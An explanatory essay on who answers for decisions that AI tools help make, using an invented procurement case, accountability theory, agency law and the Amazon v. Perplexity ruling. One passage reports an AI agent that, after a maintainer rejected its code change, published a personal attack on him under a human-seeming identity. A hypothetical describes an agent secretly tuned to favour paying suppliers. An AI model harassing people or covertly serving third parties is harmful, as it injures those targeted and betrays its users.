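# Naming a Responsible Person for AI-Assisted Decisions

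## What does it mean to answer for a decision that AI helped to make?

People now give AI tools a good deal of office work, such as drafting letters, comparing prices, summarising contracts and writing code. Some of these tools are AI agents, which take actions (sending messages, changing files, buying goods) to pursue a goal someone gave them. Organisations that allow this usually require that a human remain responsible for the result, and they often name that person. A typical example is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that want to use agents. Under this framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do.

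The rule is easy to apply when one person uses one tool. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter, reads it and posts it has sent a letter. The rule is harder to apply when work passes through several people and tools before anyone approves it, as already happens at some companies. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft research sections of internal reports, which subject specialists review before anyone relies on them. At Bank of Singapore, agents read a customer's tax filings, company reports and dividend statements and draft a memo on the source of the customer's wealth, and human reviewers give final approval. Both companies can identify who approves the work, but it is less clear what that person takes on by approving it, because "responsible" has several meanings and someone can be responsible in one sense but not in the others.

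### A contract with a missing clause

An invented case makes the meanings easier to distinguish. A procurement manager at a manufacturer signs a two-year contract with a packaging firm. Two analysts helped her. The quotes analyst had an AI agent collect prices from several packaging firms, and the agent entered them correctly in a spreadsheet. The terms analyst gave the chosen firm's forty-page draft contract to an AI tool and asked for a one-page summary. The summary covered price, delivery times and notice periods, but left out a clause under which the manufacturer pays a penalty in any quarter when it orders less than an agreed minimum. The terms analyst read the summary, found it clear, and saved it in a shared folder under his own name.

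The manager then asked her own AI agent for a memo recommending approval. Her agent started a second agent, a sub-agent, only to read the folder. The sub-agent took the contract's terms from the summary because the summary was there, and the manager's agent wrote a tidy two-page memo that didn't mention the penalty. The manager read the memo and signed the contract. Eight months later orders fell, and the packaging firm sent an invoice for the penalty.

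The spreadsheet, the summary, the sub-agent's extract and the memo are each an AI contribution, meaning one identifiable piece of work that an AI tool did towards the decision. An accountability chain links such contributions, in order, through the people who used, reviewed and approved them, to the person who answers for the outcome. The spreadsheet enters this chain separately. In the part that matters here, the terms analyst put the AI tool's summary in the folder, the sub-agent took its extract from the folder, the manager's agent used that extract in its memo, and the memo went to the manager, who signed for the company.

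The people and firms along the chain have different roles. A *directing user* gives an AI tool its task and directs its work. A *contributor* supplies work that goes into the decision, with or without AI. An *approver* must consent before the work can take effect. The *named decision-maker* is the identified human whom an organisation or a law treats as answerable. The chain also includes the *employer* and the *AI supplier*, which is often several companies. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tooling providers and the firms that build finished systems. One person can hold several roles, as the manager does, but an approver need not have directed any of the tools whose work she approves.

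| Who | Role | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes analyst | Directing user of the quotes agent; contributor | That an agent collected the prices | What the contract's terms were |
| Terms analyst | Directing user of the summary tool; contributor | That an AI tool wrote the summary | That the summary lacked the penalty clause |
| Manager | Directing user of the memo agent; approver; named decision-maker | That her agent wrote the memo | That an AI tool wrote the summary, that a sub-agent relied on it, or that the contract had a penalty clause |
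| Company | Employer | That its staff had AI tools | Who used them on this contract, and how |
| AI suppliers | Suppliers of the tools | That summaries sometimes drop details | That this contract existed |

(The packaging firm knew about the clause all along, of course. It wrote it.)

Nobody in the table lied or hid anything, and the full contract was in the folder the whole time. Every tool produced roughly what its instructions called for. But the person who could sign did not know that a machine had written the summary, and the person who knew this had no authority to sign. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a general version of this problem, using an idea from management theory called the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. When A delegates to B and B to C, a wide zone lets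 small mismatches between what A meant and what C received pass down the line. The manager wanted to know what she was agreeing to, but by the time her request reached the sub-agent, it had become a request for a list of terms, and there was such a list in the folder.

Tomašev and colleagues also insist that delegation assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, rather than only dividing a job into pieces. This is harder to reconcile with a chain of delegation that includes software.

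### Four meanings of "responsible"

People can give different answers about who was responsible for the penalty and all be correct, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain that uses the word in different ways. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, he distinguished four varieties: the duties of a role, causing something, liability, and the mental capacity to be responsible at all. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt this scheme to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They define responsibility as a relation between an actor and an occurrence, assume that humans have the capacity to be responsible, and treat moral responsibility as a separate category.

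The broadest sense of responsibility is causing an outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a test under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Many things can pass this test, because it doesn't single out one cause. The tool's omission, the terms analyst's failure to compare the summary with the contract, the manager's signature and the fall in orders were all causes of the unexpected bill. The quotes agent's spreadsheet helped to bring about the contract but had nothing to do with the missed clause, which is why it is useful to specify the occurrence in question.

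Accountability is narrower, and it is the sense closest to what people mean by "answering for" a decision. The standard definition comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His 2007 article about European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct. The forum, which might be a boss, a court, a parliament or a professional body, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the company's finance director calls the manager in about the invoice, the finance director is the forum. The manager has to explain why she signed, and she may face a warning or a smaller budget.

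A complete log of everything the agents did would provide transparency, which Bovens counts as a help to accountability but no substitute for it, because keeping a log doesn't oblige anyone to justify what was done. Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because without it an account is just information that someone chose to share. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because bad publicity can hurt as much as a fine, and because some forums, such as ombudsmen, get results without any formal power to punish.

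*LAAF* (2026), a recent adaptation proposed for applications built on language models, lists five elements of accountability, all of which must be present: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. The addition of standards is useful here because, if the company never decided whether an approver must read the contract itself or may rely on a memo, the finance director can judge the manager only in hindsight.

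Accountability also forms a chain. Bovens points out that in parliamentary systems it runs in the opposite direction to delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Civil servants then account to ministers, ministers to representatives, and representatives to voters. Everyone in the middle is an actor towards those above and a forum for those below. The manager is in the same position, since she answers to the finance director and the terms analyst answers to her.

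Moral blame requires more than a place in the chain. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, did not act in ignorance, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of some moral duty or standard of care. The terms analyst seems fairly open to blame, since he knew that a machine wrote the summary and had the contract to hand. The manager's case is harder because she did not know, and people would disagree about whether she should have. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm has occurred and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

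Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty for it, and it can fall on yet another party. The packaging firm will invoice the company, because the contract is with the company, regardless of which employee missed the clause. Porter and colleagues treat causing harm as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI that draws on their framework, observes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm. The two claims are consistent if one party causes the harm and the law holds another liable, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

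So the manager's name on the contract settles who has to account for the decision, but not who is to blame or legally liable. Porter and colleagues warn against assuming that finding the person with the duty to account also answers those questions.

### Why the AI tool does not answer

The AI tools belong in the chain as sources of contributions, but none of them can answer for the decision. Any of them could generate something that resembles an account. If asked why it dropped the penalty clause, the summary tool will produce a paragraph of reasons, which may or may not reflect how the omission came about. But answering for a decision also means facing consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews with 27 AI professionals, concludes that AI systems cannot bear accountability because nobody can sue them, imprison them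 or make them feel remorse. One of the professionals compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, who then goes after the owner.

Philosophers give various reasons why AI systems cannot answer for decisions, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues base their case on the claim that these systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. People can dispute that, and some legal scholars have proposed making AI systems liable in their own right. In practice, though, no legal system currently recognises an AI system as a legal person, and an AI system has no money to pay a fine and no job to lose.

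A company can still retrain, restrict or switch off an agent, but that is repairing a tool rather than imposing a consequence on it. People decide whether to make the repair, and somebody has to answer for making it or putting it off. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats updates to the AI as important because he sees better future behaviour as the purpose of accountability. He also holds that there is no accountability without sanctions. In his scheme, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI, and sanctions push that party to make the updates.

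An incident that Nguyen and colleagues analyse shows what happens when no such party can be identified. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, offered a code change to matplotlib, a prominent Python programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) concluded from the incident that agents need an "answerability chain", a traceable path from the agent's action to the person who authorised it. The chain should show who authorised the agent's scope, who could have prevented the action, and who must be responsible afterwards. In the procurement case, the candidates for these roles are at least people, and they all work for the same employer.

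### When a named person can really answer

An organisation can name someone who is in no position to answer for a decision, so having a human candidate is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility, where a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. Their evidence for it is thin (three passages in the literature and three in the interviews), though the idea is easy enough to recognise.

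Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to spell out what such a person lacks. They asked when a human who supervises an AI system can actually reduce its risks, and arrived at causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Shifted from supervising a system to answering for a decision, their analysis suggests four conditions:

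1. The person can find out who and what produced the work.
2. The person has the time and skill to judge it.
3. The person has the power to refuse.
4. The consequences fall on someone who could have acted differently.

Good intentions are a condition of effective oversight but not of answering for a decision. An overseer who does not care about the risk will oversee badly, but a manager who took a bribe to sign a poor contract can still be made to explain herself. Sterz and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that the other three conditions are enough for moral responsibility.

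Sterz and colleagues ask only that the person know enough to achieve the relevant aim, which for the manager means knowing enough to spot a bad contract. She could have opened the contract, but she couldn't tell from the folder that she had any special reason to, because the summary carried a colleague's name and didn't mention AI.

Time and skill depend heavily on how an employer designs the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up their conditions and argues that more motivating work could also help with intentions. An approver is more likely to have too much to review. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the person's other duties.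 A company that tells its manager to check every contract and also to clear thirty a week probably meets neither requirement.

The responsible person also needs real power to refuse. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which everyone ignores the human's input by default. If the company had already closed its old packaging line before the memo reached the manager, her signature would have been close to a formality.

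The last condition is the most contestable, because many institutions deliberately ignore it. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who did what. Forums can respond by holding the organisation itself to account, or any member of it, or each individual according to what he or she did. They can also hold the person at the top to account, as parliaments do with ministers, and let that person take all the blame and deal with the staff later. Making the procurement manager answer for everything in the memo is a small version of this last approach. It is quick, and the finance director does not have to reconstruct what a sub-agent read. Bovens thinks the approach often meets moral objections when someone is punished, because the penalty may bear little relation to what that person did. He considers individual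 accountability morally more adequate.

There is still a case for naming a senior person. Even if they could not have caught this particular error, they could often have set a rule that would have caught it, such as requiring summaries to carry a note of how they were made, or requiring somebody to read any contract above a certain value in full. The person who could have acted differently may therefore be whoever decided how many contracts the manager had to sign that week.

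## When does an AI tool act on behalf of a person?

The manager signed the packaging contract on the company's behalf, so the company has to pay the penalty. Her signature counts as the company's because of a relationship between two persons, with duties on both sides. Software cannot enter into such a relationship, so her AI agent did not write the memo on her behalf in the same sense, though people would naturally say it did and AI companies use the phrase freely. For contracts, the law reaches much the same result by treating the software as its user's tool. This works less well when several parties share control of the tool.

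### How one person's act becomes another's

Someone acts on your behalf when what they do counts as your own act. If a neighbour takes your proxy form to a shareholders' meeting and votes as you asked, you have voted. A neighbour who clears the snow from your path while you are away has helped you, but that doesn't count as you clearing it.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses the term proxy agency for cases in which one person's act counts as the act of a group. His *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) gives the example of a spokesperson. When a spokesperson announces that a firm will close a factory, the firm has announced it, although only one person spoke. On Ludwig's account, a spokesperson has that status because people accept certain rules, and under those rules some of what the spokesperson says counts as the firm's announcement. The same words from an employee without that status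 would not count. The members of the group contribute to the announcement by giving the spokesperson that role, so it still expresses their agency.

Ludwig was writing about human groups, but his account also helps with machines because it draws attention to what the go-between has to do. The owner of a vending machine can sell chocolate while she is asleep. She set the machine up and customers know what it is for, which is enough to make the sale hers. A spokesperson, unlike the machine, agrees to represent people, and can also refuse, resign or betray them. So a person can do something without being there in at least two ways, through a device or through a representative, and only a representative has to accept the job.

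### What agency law requires

Agency law governs people who represent others. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), an American course text, introduces it as the simplest case in which the law treats one person's actions as another's. The American Law Institute published the standard statement of the American rules, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in 2006 as a summary of judge-made law. Courts rely on it heavily, although it is not a statute.

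Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests first in whatever the relationship covers. Computer scientists use the word "agent" quite differently. The software that Desai (2026) calls an AI agent carries out a user's instructions, but it need not consent to anything or be loyal to anyone. From here on, "legal agent" always refers to a person.

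An AI agent easily meets some of the Restatement's requirements. The manager showed her assent when she asked for the memo, and the memo was for her use. She also had the right to control the work, the requirement that most often separates agency from other useful arrangements. The law professor DeMott illustrates this in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* with *Batzel v. Smith*, a dispute over a website that published an allegedly defamatory e-mail. The site's commercial sponsor had paid $8,000 towards it and presumably hoped to benefit. But the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not its agent and the sponsor was not liable for the e-mail.

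An AI tool does not meet the consent requirement for legal agency. An agent's consent means taking on obligations, and a program has no legal capacity to do so, even if it outputs words of agreement. The Restatement allows only persons to be principals or agents. Its official commentary on the definition of a person describes computer programs as, "at present", instrumentalities of the people who use them. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares them to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, likewise excludes machines and programs, even when they serve as intermediaries.

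Software cannot currently be a legal agent because it lacks the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties, not because it lacks intelligence. As DeMott explains, a child with minimal ability can act as an adult's legal agent and bind the adult to a contract that would not bind the child. A corporation can also be a legal agent, though it has no mind. A legislature could give software the required legal capacity, but improving the software will not create it.

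Users do not escape responsibility when the law treats their software as a tool. An employer may avoid liability if an employee injures someone while acting outside his job, which lawyers call a "frolic." DeMott holds that a malfunctioning program has no equivalent of a frolic. Even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction, the user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty machine.

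The same reasoning simplifies the chain in the procurement example, perhaps too much. A human legal agent who passes work to a subagent is normally responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The manager's AI agent started a sub-agent but has no legal responsibility to anyone. The law treats the company as having acted through the manager, and treats everything below her on that branch as equipment.

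### When a representative goes too far

Whether a legal agent's act binds the principal depends on the agent's authority, which the Restatement divides into two kinds. An agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. An act also binds the principal under *apparent authority*, when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

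One of DeMott's two cases on how far apparent authority extends is *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, from 1917. Edison's company wanted singers to perform beside its recordings so that audiences could compare them. The company had privately told its agent to promise the singers payment only out of each recital's takings. The agent instead promised unconditional payment, which was normal for recitals, and the court held the company to that promise. The singers could not have known about the private limit, and the company had put the agent in a position where they would expect the usual terms.

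In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), CSX put too much trust in an e-mail address. Albert Arillotta used an address at Recovery Express's domain to agree to buy old railcars from CSX, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. He held no position at Recovery Express, which had only let him use its offices and e-mail. The court refused to make Recovery Express pay, reasoning that if an address were enough to show authority, even a night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president.

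Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent believes. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends mostly on what the principal did and how the outsider interpreted it. A company that gives an AI agent a purchasing account with a title such as "procurement assistant" has told suppliers more than Recovery Express told CSX.

### Contracts that software makes

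American legislators had already dealt with automated contracts at the turn of the century, so they did not need to borrow from agency law. The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review at the time. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. DeMott points out that the Act's definition of a "person" does not include it.

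Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. The Act provides no rule for deciding to whom the action is attributable.

State law governs this question, chiefly through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and allows any kind of evidence to show this. The test sounds circular when a machine sent the record, but the official comments clarify it with examples. In one, a person programs a computer to order goods when stock information falls within set limits, and the purchase order it issues is that person's act.

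Section 14 confirms that electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. An organisation that wants a human to review a contract before it takes effect must arrange this itself, because the contract will be valid without that review.

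UETA's drafters acknowledged in the comments that they were thinking of programs that work within fixed limits. They added that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They probably meant something like a language model that decides for itself to read a summary instead of a contract.

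In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) produced a more recent template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. The model law also attributes an automated system's actions to people, but it specifies more directly which people. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

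It also has a provision on unexpected actions, which UETA lacks in this form. One party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that. If a buyer's system offers a thousand times the normal price, the offer is still the buyer's, but a seller who can see that something has gone wrong may not be able to hold the buyer to it. An American court would probably apply the law of mistake.

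All three texts assume that everyone knows who is using the system. That assumption came under strain in a lawsuit about online shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent known in the company's litigation with Amazon as the Assistant. A customer can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through the customer's own account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not permit this. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

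Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. Perplexity replied publicly in terms of human representation, accusing Amazon of not believing in a customer's right to hire help, including "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", Customer Experience Dive reported.

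On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. A summary on Mondaq reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access because Perplexity had carried on after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the appeals court had held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to go out on Facebook's site. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, to certify that it had complied.

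The order did not take effect. Judge Chesney paused it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit for a longer stay, which the court granted.

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the injunction. The panel held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either anti-hacking law because Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to the opinion, quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

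The panel's reasoning had a legal step and a factual one. The legal step was that "whoever" means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's view that the Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one who accessed Amazon. This agrees with the Restatement, though the panel was interpreting a criminal statute rather than applying agency law.

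But calling the Assistant a tool leaves open whether the customer or Perplexity was using it on Amazon. The panel decided it was the customer because of how the software worked, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) describes in the opinion's own terms. When a customer asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then communicates with Amazon, which Perplexity's servers never did on the record before the panel.

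Ropes & Gray regard this fact as decisive, and the ruling is hard to read any other way. The panel compared the Assistant with a browser extension in an earlier case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did much more, but it too involved no direct contact between the company's servers and the website's. *Power Ventures* was less of an obstacle than Judge Chesney had thought, because the judges in that case had concentrated on authorisation and assumed that the company had gained access. An AI agent that contacts shops from its supplier's servers might well be treated differently, even if the customer typed the same request.

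The panel was also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about such laws in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI browser. California's law is broader because it also covers causing access, but McCarthy reports that the panel again identified the customer as the person who gained or caused access.

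It is odd that so much depends on which computer sends the request. The customer decided what to buy, but Perplexity's servers worked out where to click. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, thinks the panel got both the law and the technology right. It said after the ruling that users operate the tool and Perplexity does not. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it argued that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for its agent. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what suppliers do to help their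 users. Nobody has yet defined how much a supplier must do before it becomes the one who acts.

Amazon petitioned for a rehearing on 18 August. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's complaint that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit denied the petition on 10 September, so the August ruling stood.

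The case continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon proves this allegation, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling relied heavily on what those servers did.

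### What the ruling leaves undecided

The panel's ruling concerns one word, "access", in anti-hacking laws, as applied to one product on an early record. The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort, the law of wrongful harm, so the ruling does not settle who pays if the Assistant orders the wrong medicine and someone is hurt. The judges also did not have to decide when a purchase by the Assistant binds the customer.

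They did say in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. This could be uncomfortable for customers, because if they are the ones visiting Amazon, they are also the ones breaking its rules when they send an AI agent there. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, and finds no easy answer. He thinks it would be bad if people had to check whether they were allowed to visit every website, but he also sees why the law might respect a site owner's clearly stated wishes.

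Constantin reports that in September Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and telling Muse's users that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant could not see people's passwords.

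### Tool or representative?

Some lawyers think it is enough to treat software as a tool. They argue that its output is an extension of what its user does, no matter how sophisticated the software is, and that existing contract and tort law can deal with the results. On this view, there is no reason to ask whether software can be loyal or what it believes.

The opposing argument begins with the discretion that an AI agent has and a typewriter lacks. Someone who tells an AI agent to book a hotel in Leeds has left it to choose the price, the location and whether the booking is refundable. Incomplete instructions are an old problem in agency law. Legal agents have implied authority to do what a task reasonably requires, and they are expected to interpret their instructions in light of what the principal wants. Computer scientists who try to make AI systems follow their users' intentions are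 working on a similar problem, but they have paid less attention to two central concerns of agency law, loyalty and the outsiders with whom an agent deals.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong: the agent may know things the principal does not, exercise too much discretion, or serve someone else's interests. Kolt doubts that employers' usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make decisions people cannot easily interpret, at great speed and scale. One can therefore use the analogy to spot problems without believing that software is a legal agent, and to that extent the two camps do not really disagree.

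Unlike a human agent, an AI tool owes no duty of loyalty. Suppose the manager had sent a human buyer to choose a packaging firm, and the buyer took a secret commission from the winner. The buyer would have breached a duty to the company, which could recover the money. Now suppose she had instead used an AI agent that its supplier had secretly tuned to favour certain firms in return for payment. The software would have breached no duty, so the company would have to find a claim against the supplier, perhaps under their contract or a law against deceptive practices.

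Another possibility is that the supplier is the legal agent and the software is the *supplier's* tool. A corporation can consent and owe duties, so in principle it can be an agent. Amazon's statement on Comet suggests this view by comparing AI shopping applications to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which are businesses that deal with other businesses for their customers. Whether a particular AI supplier has agreed to act for its users, rather than just provide them with software, would depend on its terms and on what it actually does, though most suppliers would probably prefer just to provide software.

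### Is the company bound?

In the procurement example as it stands, the company is in a weak position under either view, because a manager with authority to sign contracts signed this one. The AI tools gave her bad information, but none of them committed the company to anything, and her failure to learn about the penalty clause doesn't remove it from the contract.

The case is harder when the AI agent deals with the packaging firm directly. Suppose the manager lets her agent place monthly orders but tells it never to order more than 50,000 boxes. One month it orders 80,000 from the company's usual account, and the packaging firm delivers them.

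Under the tool view, the order is the company's own, as it would be if the manager had mistyped the number. Under the agency analogy, the AI agent had no actual authority to go above 50,000, but it had apparent authority for the same reason as Edison's agent. The company put it in charge of ordering, the order looked normal, and the packaging firm didn't know about the limit. Either way, the company has to pay for the boxes. This fits Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, which says the purpose of agency law is to let people act through others without letting them escape the consequences of that choice.

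If the agent orders five million boxes, the company has a better chance of avoiding the contract. On the agency analogy, the packaging firm would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to place the order. On the tool view, the company would argue that it made a mistake which the packaging firm must have noticed. These arguments rest on much the same facts, but the agency analogy requires the packaging firm to prove apparent authority, whereas the tool view requires the company to prove a mistake that excuses it.

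The analogy is weaker if the packaging firm's own software accepted the order. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider believed, and nobody at the packaging firm formed any such belief. Section 14 of UETA fits better because it allows two electronic agents to form a contract without any human knowing.

The analogy is more helpful with the missing penalty clause. A human assistant who read the forty pages and noticed the clause would have had a duty to tell the manager, and the law would usually have treated the company as knowing what its assistant knew. That could matter if, say, the company later claimed that the packaging firm's salesman had misled it about penalties. A summary tool that processed the clause and left it out had no such duty, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the company as knowing the contents of a file that only its software had processed. The terms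 analyst, however, is an employee and therefore the company's legal agent. He was obliged to pass on facts he had reason to think the company would want for the decision, arguably including the fact that a machine had written the summary.

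## Who is legally liable when the AI tool is wrong?

The manager has to answer to her finance director for the packaging contract, but she will not pay the penalty. To decide who pays, a court asks who made the contract, who was careless, whom the careless person worked for and, sometimes, who sold the product that failed. The answer to any of these questions may be someone who never saw the decision. A claimant who could sue either the employee or the employer will usually sue the employer, because few employees could cover a large loss, while most employers have assets or insurance.

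Courts have decided very few cases about AI errors, so much of what lawyers say about liability is prediction. The most thorough prediction for English law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group with government backing, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. The statement covers unintended harm but leaves out several subjects, including data protection and the formation of contracts by AI.

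The statement is not binding, but a judge is unlikely to ignore it. English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and the law firm Mills & Reeve expects this one to be highly influential too, in *FutureProof* (2026).

### Employers answer for staff, not for software

Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, pay for another's wrong. As the taskforce points out, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool itself, because the rule requires a wrongdoer whom the law can hold liable, and an AI system has no legal personality. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that advised the drafters, regards this as no different from any other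 case of wrongdoing by staff.

If a clerk carelessly leaves a figure out of a report and an outsider loses money by relying on it, the outsider may be able to make the clerk's employer pay. When an AI tool leaves out the same figure, the outsider has to find a person who was careless in choosing the tool, setting it up or checking its work, and there may not be one.

Non-delegable duties, which an organisation keeps even when it gives the work to someone else, fill part of this gap. Examples are a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust is liable and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary by another law firm, adds that the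 trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust could then ask a court to make the developer contribute, under a 1978 Act that lets liable parties share the cost of compensation.

The taskforce added this analysis after consulting on a draft that dealt only with vicarious liability. It helps patients more than it helps most people, because such duties are rare. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) mentions prisons, care homes and schools as other places where they may arise. A manufacturer that buys cardboard boxes doesn't owe such a duty to anyone who might lose money on the contract.

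### Who has to take care

The taskforce expects AI suppliers and their customers to divide liability mainly by contract, through warranties, caps on damages and promises to cover each other's losses. Where no contract settles the matter, the claim is usually in negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind.

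Using an AI tool rarely changes whether a professional owes a duty. A radiologist owes one to her patient whether she reads the scan by eye or with software. It is less certain whether the companies that made the software owe one too. In the taskforce's view, the developer of a scan-reading application may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of a foundation model, the general-purpose system that others build such applications on, is unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test properly.

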